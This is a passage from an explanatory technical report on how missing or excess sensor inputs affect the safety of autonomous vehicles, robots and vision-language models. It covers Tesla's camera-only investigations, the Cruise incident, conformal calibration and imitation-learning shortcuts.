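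In the same letter, NHTSA requests the emails, test records and safety assessments behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", because the document appears relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reported that NHTSA was demanding the document itself, but Tesla had already submitted it during the earlier stage. The title suggests that radar would have helped, but the test records would be much better evidence.

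Tesla started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It would probably not have changed the other six, although later software may do better.

Radar keeps working in fog and dust, so it could help prevent such crashes, but it is less clear how much the radar that Tesla removed would have helped. Waymo (2020) says that traditional automotive radars can track moving objects and that its own newer design is better at detecting objects that are barely moving or stopped. A traditional radar may therefore be of little use in dust if the car ahead has already stopped.

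The case seems to have been unresolved in late 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". An AI-generated article dated 5 December, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), still described the investigation as open.

### Unexpected braking

NHTSA's other inquiry concerned false alarms. It opened in February 2022 after 354 owners complained that their Model 3 or Model Y had braked for no apparent reason (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). The inquiry grew to cover 695,000 vehicles and 1,182 complaints to the agency, while Tesla had 25,731 reports. Typically, a car lost 10 to 20 mph within three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead of it, often in sunshine with shadows on the road.

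The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), it had found no collisions, and new reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before the closure. Tesla had released software changes aimed at the unexpected braking in February and March 2022 but had not restored the radar. The decline in reports is therefore evidence that better software can solve at least some problems of a camera-only car.

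The inquiry does not support the view that removing radar reduced false alarms. NHTSA noted that some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the switch to cameras in mid-2021. Complaints also rose when the problem was in the news, so complaint counts are an imperfect measure of how often the cars braked unnecessarily. The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

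False alarms can also fall because of a change that makes a car more dangerous. Suppose the software brakes when it is at least 60% confident that there is an obstacle, and an update raises the threshold to 90%. The car will brake for fewer shadows, but also for fewer real obstacles that it detects only faintly. Better perception would reduce both kinds of error, whereas a higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed obstacles.

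Complaints are a poor way to tell these apart, because drivers notice a sudden slowdown but seldom notice that the software missed an obstacle they avoided themselves. In its July letter, NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and how each change affected the number of hazards detected and missed.

### The Cruise collision

A car can have several kinds of sensor and still misinterpret what has happened. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, used cameras, lidar and radar. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

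Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The car then misclassified the impact as a side collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found: the car did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

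Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision because it gets the car out of traffic, but this car had a person underneath it, and only driving on would have been worse. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, points out that her legs were partly in view of one of the cameras. The car therefore had some of the missing information, but its software did not recognise the legs and had in effect lost track of the pedestrian.

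Koopman suggests that the car should have waited for a remote operator to confirm that it was safe to move. Shields work on the same principle. Immediately after hitting something, the car could not rule out that it had hit a person, so it should have stayed where it was. Staying there might have blocked traffic, but that would have been a much smaller harm. The rule would have worked with the sensors the car already had.

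Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, the state did so partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision.

### Fewer sensors of the same kinds

Waymo has also reduced its number of sensors, but it still uses cameras, lidar and radar. Its sixth-generation vehicle has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, as well as microphones to detect sirens (Waymo, 2024). The previous generation had 29 cameras, 5 lidars and 6 radars, according to Electrek, so the total for these three types fell from 40 to 23, or by 42%. Waymo began driverless operation with the new system in February 2026.

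Waymo's new cameras have 17-megapixel sensors, and the company says it would need more cameras if it used 5- or 8-megapixel ones. A sharper camera can cover a wider angle with the same detail, which makes some neighbouring cameras redundant. It cannot replace radar, because fog that hides an object from one camera also hides it from a sharper one. Waymo saved money by removing sensors whose information largely overlapped, whereas Tesla removed a type of sensor that fails under different conditions from cameras.

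Waymo's published safety record cannot show whether its choice was right. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports that Waymo's cars had at least 82% fewer crashes than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, in each of three categories of serious crash. Those figures cover more than 170 million driverless miles through 2025, before the sixth generation began driverless service. They reflect Waymo's detailed maps, driving software and choice of routes as well as its sensors.

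### Isolating the effect of a sensor

Comparing Tesla's record with Waymo's would not isolate the effect of the sensors, because almost everything else differs too. Tesla's FSD has a human supervisor and drives wherever its owner takes it, whereas Waymo's taxis drive themselves in selected areas. Tesla's robotaxis would be a closer match, but they had covered only 380,000 miles, less than 0.2% of Waymo's driverless distance, according to a column quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026). Even if they had had no serious crashes over that distance, the 95% upper confidence bound on their serious crash rate would be one per 127,000 miles.

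The nine crashes in EA26002 amount to one for every 356,000 vehicles, but the risk depends on how many miles those vehicles drove with FSD in glare, fog or dust, and that mileage is unknown. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help but would not separate foggy miles from clear ones.

The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla receives no automatic report when a crash destroys the car's data link, so some of the worst crashes may be missing.

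Tesla's gradual changeover allows better comparisons. The Drive reported that NHTSA's ratings divide the 2021 Model 3 and Model Y at 27 April, when production switched to cars without radar. Cars built just before and just after the switch are nearly identical and probably had similar owners. But they also ran different software, because Tesla had to rewrite functions that had relied on radar.

A later software update switched some cars from radar to cameras without changing their hardware. Tesla's service bulletin *Disable Front Radar Sensor* describes this for 2021 and 2022 Model S cars running version 2022.20.9 or later. A researcher with Tesla's data could compare the change in those cars' safety with the change in similar cars that received the same update but never used radar. Suppose near-misses per million miles rose from 8 to 9 in the cars that lost radar and fell from 10 to 9 in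 the others. The estimated effect of losing radar would then be two extra near-misses per million miles, because the rate in the first group should otherwise have fallen by one, as it did in the second. This assumes that the update's other changes helped both groups equally.

A randomised trial would avoid that assumption. Tesla or another company would equip every car with radar, train one version of the software to use it and another to drive without it, and assign the versions at random. Both versions would need the same amount of development, because unplugging the radar from software that depends on it would exaggerate the radar's value. The company would then record hazards missed, false alarms and miles driven separately for each kind of visibility.

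Such a trial would have to be large if it counted only crashes. If cars without radar crashed once per million miles in poor visibility and radar halved that rate, the trial would need nearly 70 crashes in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each group would have to drive about 45 million miles in fog, glare or dust.

Measuring how far away each version of the car detects a vehicle would take far less driving than comparing fleets, and that distance directly affects how fast the car can go and still stop in time. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo reports that, while training its models, it found visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more removed. This is more direct evidence than a fleet comparison, but it comes from a company with a commercial interest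 in the answer and includes no figures that others could check. NHTSA has asked Tesla for detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and for any tests of performance in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 switch.

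## Whether an agent knows what it cannot observe

A machine with a poor view is much less dangerous if it detects the problem, because it can then slow down, stop or ask for help. NHTSA suspects that Tesla's software often fails to detect poor visibility in glare and fog. Whether an agent becomes cautious when it loses information depends largely on whether its model of the world includes what is missing.

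In Kaelbling and colleagues' two-door problem, the tiger's position is a known unknown, meaning that the agent's model includes it but its value is uncertain. An agent that knows its hearing is poor can therefore allow for that. A robot whose engineers choose its state variables by hand has similar protection, because standard estimation software calculates a wider margin of error when readings are poor. An agent that learns its model from data may instead have an unknown unknown, a quantity missing from the model. The agent cannot be uncertain about such a quantity, so being unable to observe it does not make the agent more cautious.

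### A robot arm with wax and rice

Kim and colleagues studied this problem in robots that act on a learned world model. A world model is a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. A classifier labels latent states as safe or unsafe. The safety controller works only with latent states, so it cannot guard against a hazard they do not encode.

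In the wax experiment, the arm held a pan over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from exceeding 72°C. Kim and colleagues trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recordings of a person making the arm lift the pan. For each model they trained a safety filter, which lets the robot's ordinary program run until the filter predicts trouble, then takes over with a fallback behaviour. The ordinary program left the pan on the hotplate. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with infrared, but in only three with colour alone.

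The colour-only filter often took over well before the wax overheated, but then usually left the pan where it was. It seems that its world model could not predict whether lifting the pan was safer than leaving it, which would give the filter no basis for lifting it. When Kim and colleagues had the models predict the outcomes of recorded actions, the colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one example, the colour-only model predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax.

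With rice, the colour-only model made the opposite error. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. A camera can show a spill once it happens but not whether the bottle is full. A touch sensor on the gripper gives some indication of that. In 50 runs with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the probability of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. The model with touch did this only once. Half of the 650 training recordings used an empty bottle, so a calibrated model without touch should have put the probability of a spill at roughly one half for any tilt steep enough to empty a full bottle.

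### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an estimation gap, because the colour images do not show whether the robot is breaking the safety rule now. The rice problem is a prediction gap, because the images show a failure once it has happened but the robot cannot use them to foresee it.

To detect estimation gaps, they trained a simple classifier on each sensor's data and used it to estimate the mutual information between the data and the safety label. They divided the result by the label's entropy, so a score of 1 means the data fully determines whether the situation is safe.

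| Task and sensor | Share of safety information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

The 87% accuracy for wax in colour is misleading because safe moments were much more common than unsafe ones. If one moment in ten is unsafe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time but provides no information. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe moments and its accuracy on unsafe ones, is only 50%. The colour classifier's balanced accuracy was 63%. If one moment in ten was unsafe, its two accuracy figures together imply that it caught only about a third of the unsafe moments.

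The wax results are based on only four held-out recordings. The information score is a lower bound, since a better classifier might extract more information from the same images.

A model can score highly and still have a prediction gap. Colour scored 0.962 for rice, because spilled rice is easy to see. Kim and colleagues therefore also ran the world models 16 steps ahead and compared their predictions with what happened. Overall accuracy was similar, at 98.2% for colour and 98.5% for colour with touch, but when the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right three times out of four. A designer who looked only at the overall figures might have left out the touch sensor.

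A safety controller trained with an estimation gap can learn to avoid evidence of a failure instead of the failure. Kim and colleagues simulated a vehicle that starts in a hot area and overheats if it stays. Its colour images show burn marks only after it has left the area. With only colour images, the controller learned to stop inside the hot area, where the vehicle overheated but the burn marks never appeared in an image. With infrared images, the controller learned to drive out in time.

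### Training with sensors that the robot will not have

A robot can benefit from a sensor it has only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the matching infrared images. At run time it used the colour camera alone, and its safety filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

After the extra training, the model treated temperature as something that mattered but that it could not observe. It predicted the consequences of actions much better than the ordinary colour model, presumably because it had learned how heat builds up on the hotplate and falls once the pan is lifted. Its information score was 0.15, no better than the ordinary colour model's. Under the data processing inequality, extra training cannot make the colour images more informative.

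Without an infrared camera, the filter still could not detect how hot the wax was at a given moment, so it took over earlier and less consistently. Kim and colleagues measured the heat by the wax's brightness in infrared images, where 0.75 marked overheating. The filter with an infrared camera took over at an average of 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07), while the filter that had infrared only in training took over at an average of 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21). Taking over earlier would keep the wax from burning but limit how much a person could heat it.

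This remedy suits limits that designers impose for privacy or cost. A manufacturer that does not want microphones or thermal cameras in customers' homes could still use them in its own laboratory. It would have to accept a robot that chooses roughly the right response to a hazard but often acts too soon.

### Setting a threshold from past failures

To address the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues left the world model unchanged and adjusted how much predicted risk the controller would accept. They used conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses past cases to set a threshold that limits how often the system misses a failure.

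The method uses the spill probability that each model predicted just before each of 50 spills. For a target miss rate of 12%, it sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest of these 50 predictions. It assumes that the next spill resembles the earlier ones, so that its prediction is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 51. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. The method misses the next spill only if its prediction is among the lowest six, which has a probability of 6/51, or 11.8%. The model's probabilities need not be accurate, because the method uses only their order.

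The colour-only model had given many real spills a very low probability, so its threshold was 0.02. The robot had to stop whenever the predicted chance of a spill was 2% or more. With touch, the threshold was 0.24. Kim and colleagues then ran each controller 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

| Controller | Threshold | Spills with a full bottle | Pours completed with an empty bottle |
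|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

Calibration made the two controllers equally safe, with a spill rate close to the 12% target. However, the controller without touch reached that rate by refusing most of the pours that would have been harmless. An agent that cannot tell safe cases from dangerous ones can reduce its misses only by refusing more of both.

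Conformal calibration also requires examples of failure. The lowest miss rate that n past failures can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), with the threshold set at the lowest prediction among them. A developer who wants a miss rate of at most 1% needs at least 99 failures. Spilling rice that many times does little harm, but failures such as burning a person would have to be simulated. The guarantee would then hold only to the extent that simulated failures resemble real ones.

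### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used conformal calibration to decide when a robot should consult a person. Its system, KnowNo, plans the robot's actions with a language model, which writes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and KnowNo reads the probability the model gives to each option's letter.

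Ren and colleagues calibrated the system on 400 scenarios with known answers, choosing a threshold that the language model's score for the right option should pass in, say, 85% of new scenarios. If only one option passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both options pass and the robot asks. If the scores are 0.80 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl passes, so the robot puts it in the microwave without asking.

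In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, KnowNo settled on the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the plan was right only 62% of the time. Ren and colleagues also tested a weaker language model, GPT-3.5, without the physical robot. It still settled on the right plan in 87% of cases, but had to ask for help in 86%. The weaker model took more human time but didn't make more mistakes, much as the missing touch sensor meant forgoing harmless pours. The guarantee covers the plan but not its execution, and the physical robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

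KnowNo's guarantee also depends on the language model's text input listing every relevant object. If a box hides the plastic bowl, the text lists only the metal one and the instruction no longer seems ambiguous. A developer could calibrate on scenes in which the camera misses objects as often as it does in real use. That would restore the overall success rate by making the robot ask more often, but the robot still could not tell which scenes contained a hidden bowl. If the developer narrows the camera's view after calibration, new scenes no longer resemble the calibration scenes, and the guarantee lapses until the developer recalibrates.

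*AmbiK* (2025) later tested KnowNo and got similar results to the original on KnowNo's own data, with 79% success and an 80% help rate, but all the methods it compared did much worse on AmbiK's more complex kitchen tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that exchangeability is less plausible when an agent acts in sequence. Ren and colleagues had partly addressed this problem by treating a whole task as one case and scoring it by its least confident step.

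More recent systems apply the method to models that interpret images. *CPNav* (2026) calibrates the movements that a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, proposes for a robot searching an unfamiliar building. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) includes a version that calibrates predictions of which object in an image a person means, so that the robot can ask about the remaining candidates.

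A planner can also plan with its uncertainty instead of asking immediately. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a robot that has to put a book on a shelf. Because a radio is behind the robot's gripper, the vision-language model wrongly labels the book as already held. A planner that treats this as certain sends the robot to the shelf empty-handed. The proposed planner keeps the model's probabilities as a belief and looks for a plan that also works if the most likely interpretation of the scene is wrong.

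### Hazards outside the current view

*SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could plan safely in a simulated home without seeing all of it at once. The 25 tasks had rules such as closing a tap within three steps of opening it, or cleaning a bowl before putting an apple in it. In the limited condition, the robot could go only to objects it had already observed. In the other, a special action took it straight to any object it named, which is a form of world-state access.

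With the special action, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini completed 36% of the tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 24% in the limited condition. An unfinished task counts as a failure even if the robot did nothing dangerous, so some of this difference reflects difficulty in finding things. The model also completed fewer of the individual steps towards the goals in the limited condition, 39% compared with 51%.

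Stating the safety rules in the instructions mattered more. Without the rules, GPT-5 mini's score in the limited condition fell from 24% to zero, and the score of o4-mini, the best model tested, fell from 28% to about 1%. A better view is unlikely to help much if the planner does not check for the hazard.

Planners also lose track of hazards they have already seen. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) limited the agent to its own forward view in household tasks that normally provide views in every direction. Its vision-language models did not reliably recall earlier hazards, even though the whole history of a task could fit in their input. Adding an explicit record of what the agent had seen improved its rate of safe completion. An agent with a narrower view depends more on memory, so a limit on its view that is harmless in a short task may be dangerous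 in a long one.

### Blurred, dark and hidden images

Many of these planners rely on vision-language models to interpret the camera's images. If such a model gave vaguer or less confident answers as its images got worse, the planner could slow down or ask. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested three models on corrupted images and found that heavier corruption reduced accuracy and calibration, while the models remained overconfident. Refusing to answer improved calibration, and the models were more likely to refuse when an image was badly out of focus.

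Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, degraded 100 photographs of food in six ways and asked two small models to choose the right dish from four. One of them, Qwen2-VL, stayed accurate under most of the degradations. It was still right 92% of the time after Ferdous shrank the images to 15% of their width and height and enlarged them again, which discards about 98% of the pixels. In severe low light, however, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about as good as guessing, while its stated confidence hardly changed, at 0.87.

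Ferdous also measured the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answers. Except in severe low light, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well, although the model made so few errors that the estimates are rough. In severe low light, they were not clearly better than chance at this. Neither measure of confidence gave much sign that the darkness had removed the evidence needed to answer.

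Correcting the model's stated confidence by a fixed formula increased the average calibration error in severe low light from 0.65 to 0.76. The correction was fitted to clear images, on which the model was right 99% of the time but its stated confidence was only about 0.90. It therefore raised the model's confidence, which needed to be lowered in severe low light. Ferdous recommends checking the quality of an image before the model receives it, which is roughly the purpose of Tesla's degraded-view software. For models that control a robot's movements directly, *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) finds that overconfidence and underconfidence vary between the components of a movement, and proposes correcting each component separately.

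In other cases the model detects that evidence is missing but answers anyway. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) collected questions about ordinary photographs in which the relevant detail was usually too small, too low in resolution or hidden. Three commercial models declined only 16% of the unanswerable questions when asked to answer them, but flagged 95% when asked whether each question was answerable. A simple test on the internal activity of a smaller open model could also tell answerable from unanswerable questions while the model was answering. He and Chen suspect that training rewards answering so heavily that this information has little effect on the reply.

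Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, placed furniture in front of objects in simulated rooms and asked about the hidden objects' size or position. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, damaged the images or wording of exam questions. Both teams also tried prompts that encouraged caution. The table gives results before and after such a prompt. For He and Chen, it gives results before and after asking whether the question was answerable.

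| Model and study | Unanswerable questions it declined | Answerable questions it got right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, Zhang and colleagues | 8% → 30% | 66% → 55% |
| GPT-5, Madhusudhan and colleagues | 5% → 37% | 68% → 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Madhusudhan and colleagues | 1% → 42% | 61% → 60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, He and Chen | 23% → 97% | 97% → 77% * |
| GPT-5.4 mini, He and Chen | 12% → 89% | 100% → 90% * |

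\* Share that the model attempted or judged answerable, whether or not its answer was right.

Prompting makes the models more cautious than they are by default, but they then usually do worse on questions they could have answered. Training may work better. He and Chen trained a small open model to decide whether a question was answerable before replying, and the share of questions it correctly answered or declined rose from 57% to 86%. The models in the table are smaller or older than the best models of late 2026, so current rates may differ.

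How information goes missing also affects how often a model declines to answer. Madhusudhan and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a cautious prompt and step-by-step reasoning. It declined 79% of exam questions that they had reworded to ask for something the image could not show, 43% when they blurred, darkened or partly covered the image, and 26% when they cropped it or masked parts of it. On separate questions about long documents, it declined 86% when they removed the evidence, for instance by hiding pages, but 38% when they left the evidence in place and added a note that contradicted it. They conclude that models tend to decline when something is plainly absent and to guess when fragments remain. A designer who has to withhold part of an agent's input may therefore do better to remove it completely and tell the agent it is missing, although they did not test the effect of telling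 the agent.

An agent can often get a better view, for example by moving its camera, but this ability helps little if it does not recognise that it needs one. Zhang and colleagues showed models pairs of objects from an angle that made the smaller one look larger, or made identical ones look different. A second view raised the share of correct size judgements from 25% to 51%, while adding a depth map to the misleading view raised it only to 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the most useful of five views 71% of the time when asked to. When it first had to decide whether it needed another view, it handled only 29% of cases correctly.

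## When removing inputs improves a learned policy

The wax-heating robot failed because it lacked an input, but an extra input can also make a learned policy fail. Many robot policies come from imitation learning, in which a person demonstrates a task and a neural network learns to predict the person's actions from camera images and other readings. The recordings don't show which inputs caused an action and which merely accompanied it. If an accompanying input is easier to use than the cause, the network may learn to depend on it, and then fail when that input no longer accompanies the action.

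### Learning to brake from the brake light

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

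In the recordings, causes run along two paths:

- pedestrian ahead a moment ago → driver braked a moment ago → light on now
- pedestrian ahead a moment ago → pedestrian ahead now → driver brakes now

The brake light doesn't cause the driver to brake, but it predicts braking because both result from the pedestrian who was there a moment earlier. When the network replaces the driver in deployment, the light becomes a cause of braking. The network brakes only if the light is on, and the light comes on only if the network brakes. Because the light is off at the start, the car never brakes.

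Suppose the recordings have 10 frames a second, the driver brakes for two seconds once a minute, and the light lags the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong in only two of every 600 frames, one at the start of the braking and one at the end. It is 99.7% accurate on recorded driving, including recordings the network was not trained on.

De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input, for instance as a digit in the corner of the screen. The networks then needed many more demonstrations to match networks without this input, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the digit predicted unseen demonstrations better but scored lower when it played. De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A network that received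 the car's past path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one without it, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. Detecting this fault therefore requires running the policy, because accuracy on recorded data can't reveal it.

The remedy begins by training one network with a random mask that hides some inputs at each step. The network also receives the mask, so it learns a policy for each of the 2ⁿ selections from n inputs. It then acts under different masks, and a regression estimates how much each input adds to the total reward. In two control tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of attempts. Another version asks an expert what to do where the masked policies disagree most, but that version did not work in the video games.

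The search needs inputs that correspond to separate quantities, so images must first pass through another network that tries to separate those quantities. De Haan and colleagues tested the search only in simple settings. It also requires running policies that use the wrong inputs, which is harmless in Pong but not on a public road.

### Copying the previous action

Past frames can cause the same problem without any brake light. People's actions usually change slowly, so the previous action is a good guess at the next one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named this the copycat problem. In an example from *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), a car meets a pedestrian, continues with its previous action, and brakes late or not at all. Removing past actions from the input isn't enough,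 because networks commonly learn to infer them from the frames, according to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021).

Past frames still cause problems for recent robots, but some tasks require them. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-armed robot on four such tasks, including searching drawers for a key and putting exactly two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl.

| Images the policy received | Drawer search | Marshmallows | Mug swap | Puzzle | Average success |
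|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | 11% | 40% | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Current and regularly spaced past images | 0% | 25% | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| The same, with extra training to predict past actions | 0% | 35% | 40% | 52% | 32% |
| Current and a few selected past images | 33% | 65% | 60% | 56% | 54% |

The robot opened the same drawer again and again when it had no past images. When it received all of them, it sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper. The best policy received only key moments that a vision-language model picked out during the task, such as the first view into an open drawer.

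Mark and colleagues attribute the problem to training data that covers too few of the possible histories. Skilled demonstrators rarely miss a grasp, so once the robot misses one, its history no longer resembles anything in the data. In a simulated keypad task, they trained a policy to count the buttons it had pressed. Its count became more accurate on demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%.

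More demonstrations may eventually help. In the mug task, adding demonstrations at first made the policy with regularly spaced images worse, but with enough of them that policy matched the one with selected images. The results in *Workspace Models* (2026) are less encouraging, because success fell as tasks required longer histories and seemed to level off as demonstrations increased.

Large robot policies rely on other shortcuts too. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and calls this family of faults "a standing hazard" of imitation learning. Each fault has so far needed either its own fix or burdensome questioning of an expert during operation, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another.

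### Removing a robot's joint readings

Most robot policies receive readings of the robot's own position, such as its joint angles and the location of its gripper. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) removed these readings. They trained π0, a widely used robot policy, on 300 demonstrations of putting a pen in a holder, all at a table 80 cm high, and then changed the table's height.

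| Position readings given to the policy | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate readings | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Readings shifted by the change in table height | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Readings with random noise in training | 30/30 | 24/30 | 11/30 |
| None | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| None, with two wide-angle cameras on the wrist | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

Because the table never moved in training, the gripper's height reliably indicated what to do next, and the policy could memorise movements instead of locating the pen in the images. Shifting the readings restored perfect performance without any change to the images, which is strong evidence for this explanation. Across three tasks with small objects, removing the readings raised average success at new heights from 0% to 85%. Across the wider set of tasks, it raised success at new horizontal positions from 6% to 64%.

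To work at new locations, the policy had to output movements relative to the gripper's current position. It failed at every new location when it output absolute positions or joint angles instead. The cameras also had to show everything relevant. With only an overhead camera, the policy succeeded 22% of the time at new heights and 13% of the time at new horizontal positions.

Once the wrist had two wide-angle cameras, the overhead camera also hurt performance. At a table height of 100 cm, removing it raised the policy's success rate from 0% to 100%, presumably because a higher table looks different from above but much the same from the wrist. However, policies without position readings could need retraining for a new background, and on two-armed robots the idle arm occasionally moved unexpectedly, which could be dangerous near people.

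Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, found that changing how a policy is trained works better than removing its position readings. The readings are simpler than images, so a network reduces its training error faster by using them, and its visual part learns too little. This matters most when the robot changes from one movement to another and has to locate an object. Lu and colleagues estimated when such changes occur and, at those moments, made smaller updates to the part of the network that processes the readings.

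| Input and training | Average over eight simulated tasks | Octo, average over four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 73% | 83% |
| Images and readings, ordinary training | 63% | 73% |
| Images and readings, adjusted training | 81% | 90% |

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Octo, an open robot policy, for the test. The adjusted policies also did best on a real robot and when objects started in unfamiliar places. The position readings were therefore useful, as Blackwell's theorem would suggest, but policies trained in the ordinary way failed to use them properly. Removing the readings is a simple fix that loses some precision. In threading, for example, the policy using images alone succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 53% for the adjusted policy.

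### Editing objects out of the image

Clutter also distracts robot policies, and a designer can remove it from the image without retraining the policy. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduces BYOVLA, a system for policies that turn images and an instruction directly into movements. A vision-language model lists the objects that don't matter for the task. The system blurs each in turn and measures how much the robot's planned movement changes. If the change exceeds 2 mm, an image editor replaces the object with background.

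Hancock and colleagues used a vision-language model to list the irrelevant objects in a robot's view, then erased from the image only those that affected the robot's movement. For the Octo policy, which had to put a carrot on a plate, this restored the 67% success rate it had without clutter. Erasing every listed object did not. Hancock and colleagues think this is because Octo's training images contained clutter, so a heavily edited scene looked unfamiliar. Clutter reduced the success rate of OpenVLA, a larger policy, from 100% to 60%, and each kind of editing recovered at least half of the loss. The vision-language model often missed some of the irrelevant objects.

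*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) keeps the objects named in the instruction and erases from the image other objects that are on a list of likely distractors. When a simulated robot had to pick up a spoon among 18 similar objects, this raised success from 43.0% to 77.5%. Without an extra check to identify the spoon, success reached only 65.0%. In a task with a carrot and a plate, editing the image consistently made the policy worse, possibly because the surrounding objects helped it judge the scene or because the edits distorted the image. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) also filters the input by object and reports about 80% success in the heaviest clutter, where earlier policies fell below 10%.

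All of these results concern task success, and the editing could create a new danger. If irrelevant objects are chosen before the task begins, the editing can't account for something that becomes relevant partway through. Song and colleagues clean the scene once, at the start, and reuse the cleaned background in later frames. If a person then reached into an erased part of the table, the policy would probably receive a picture of empty table where the hand was. Hancock and colleagues likewise tested only scenes in which nothing moved except the robot and its target.

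### Charging a policy for information

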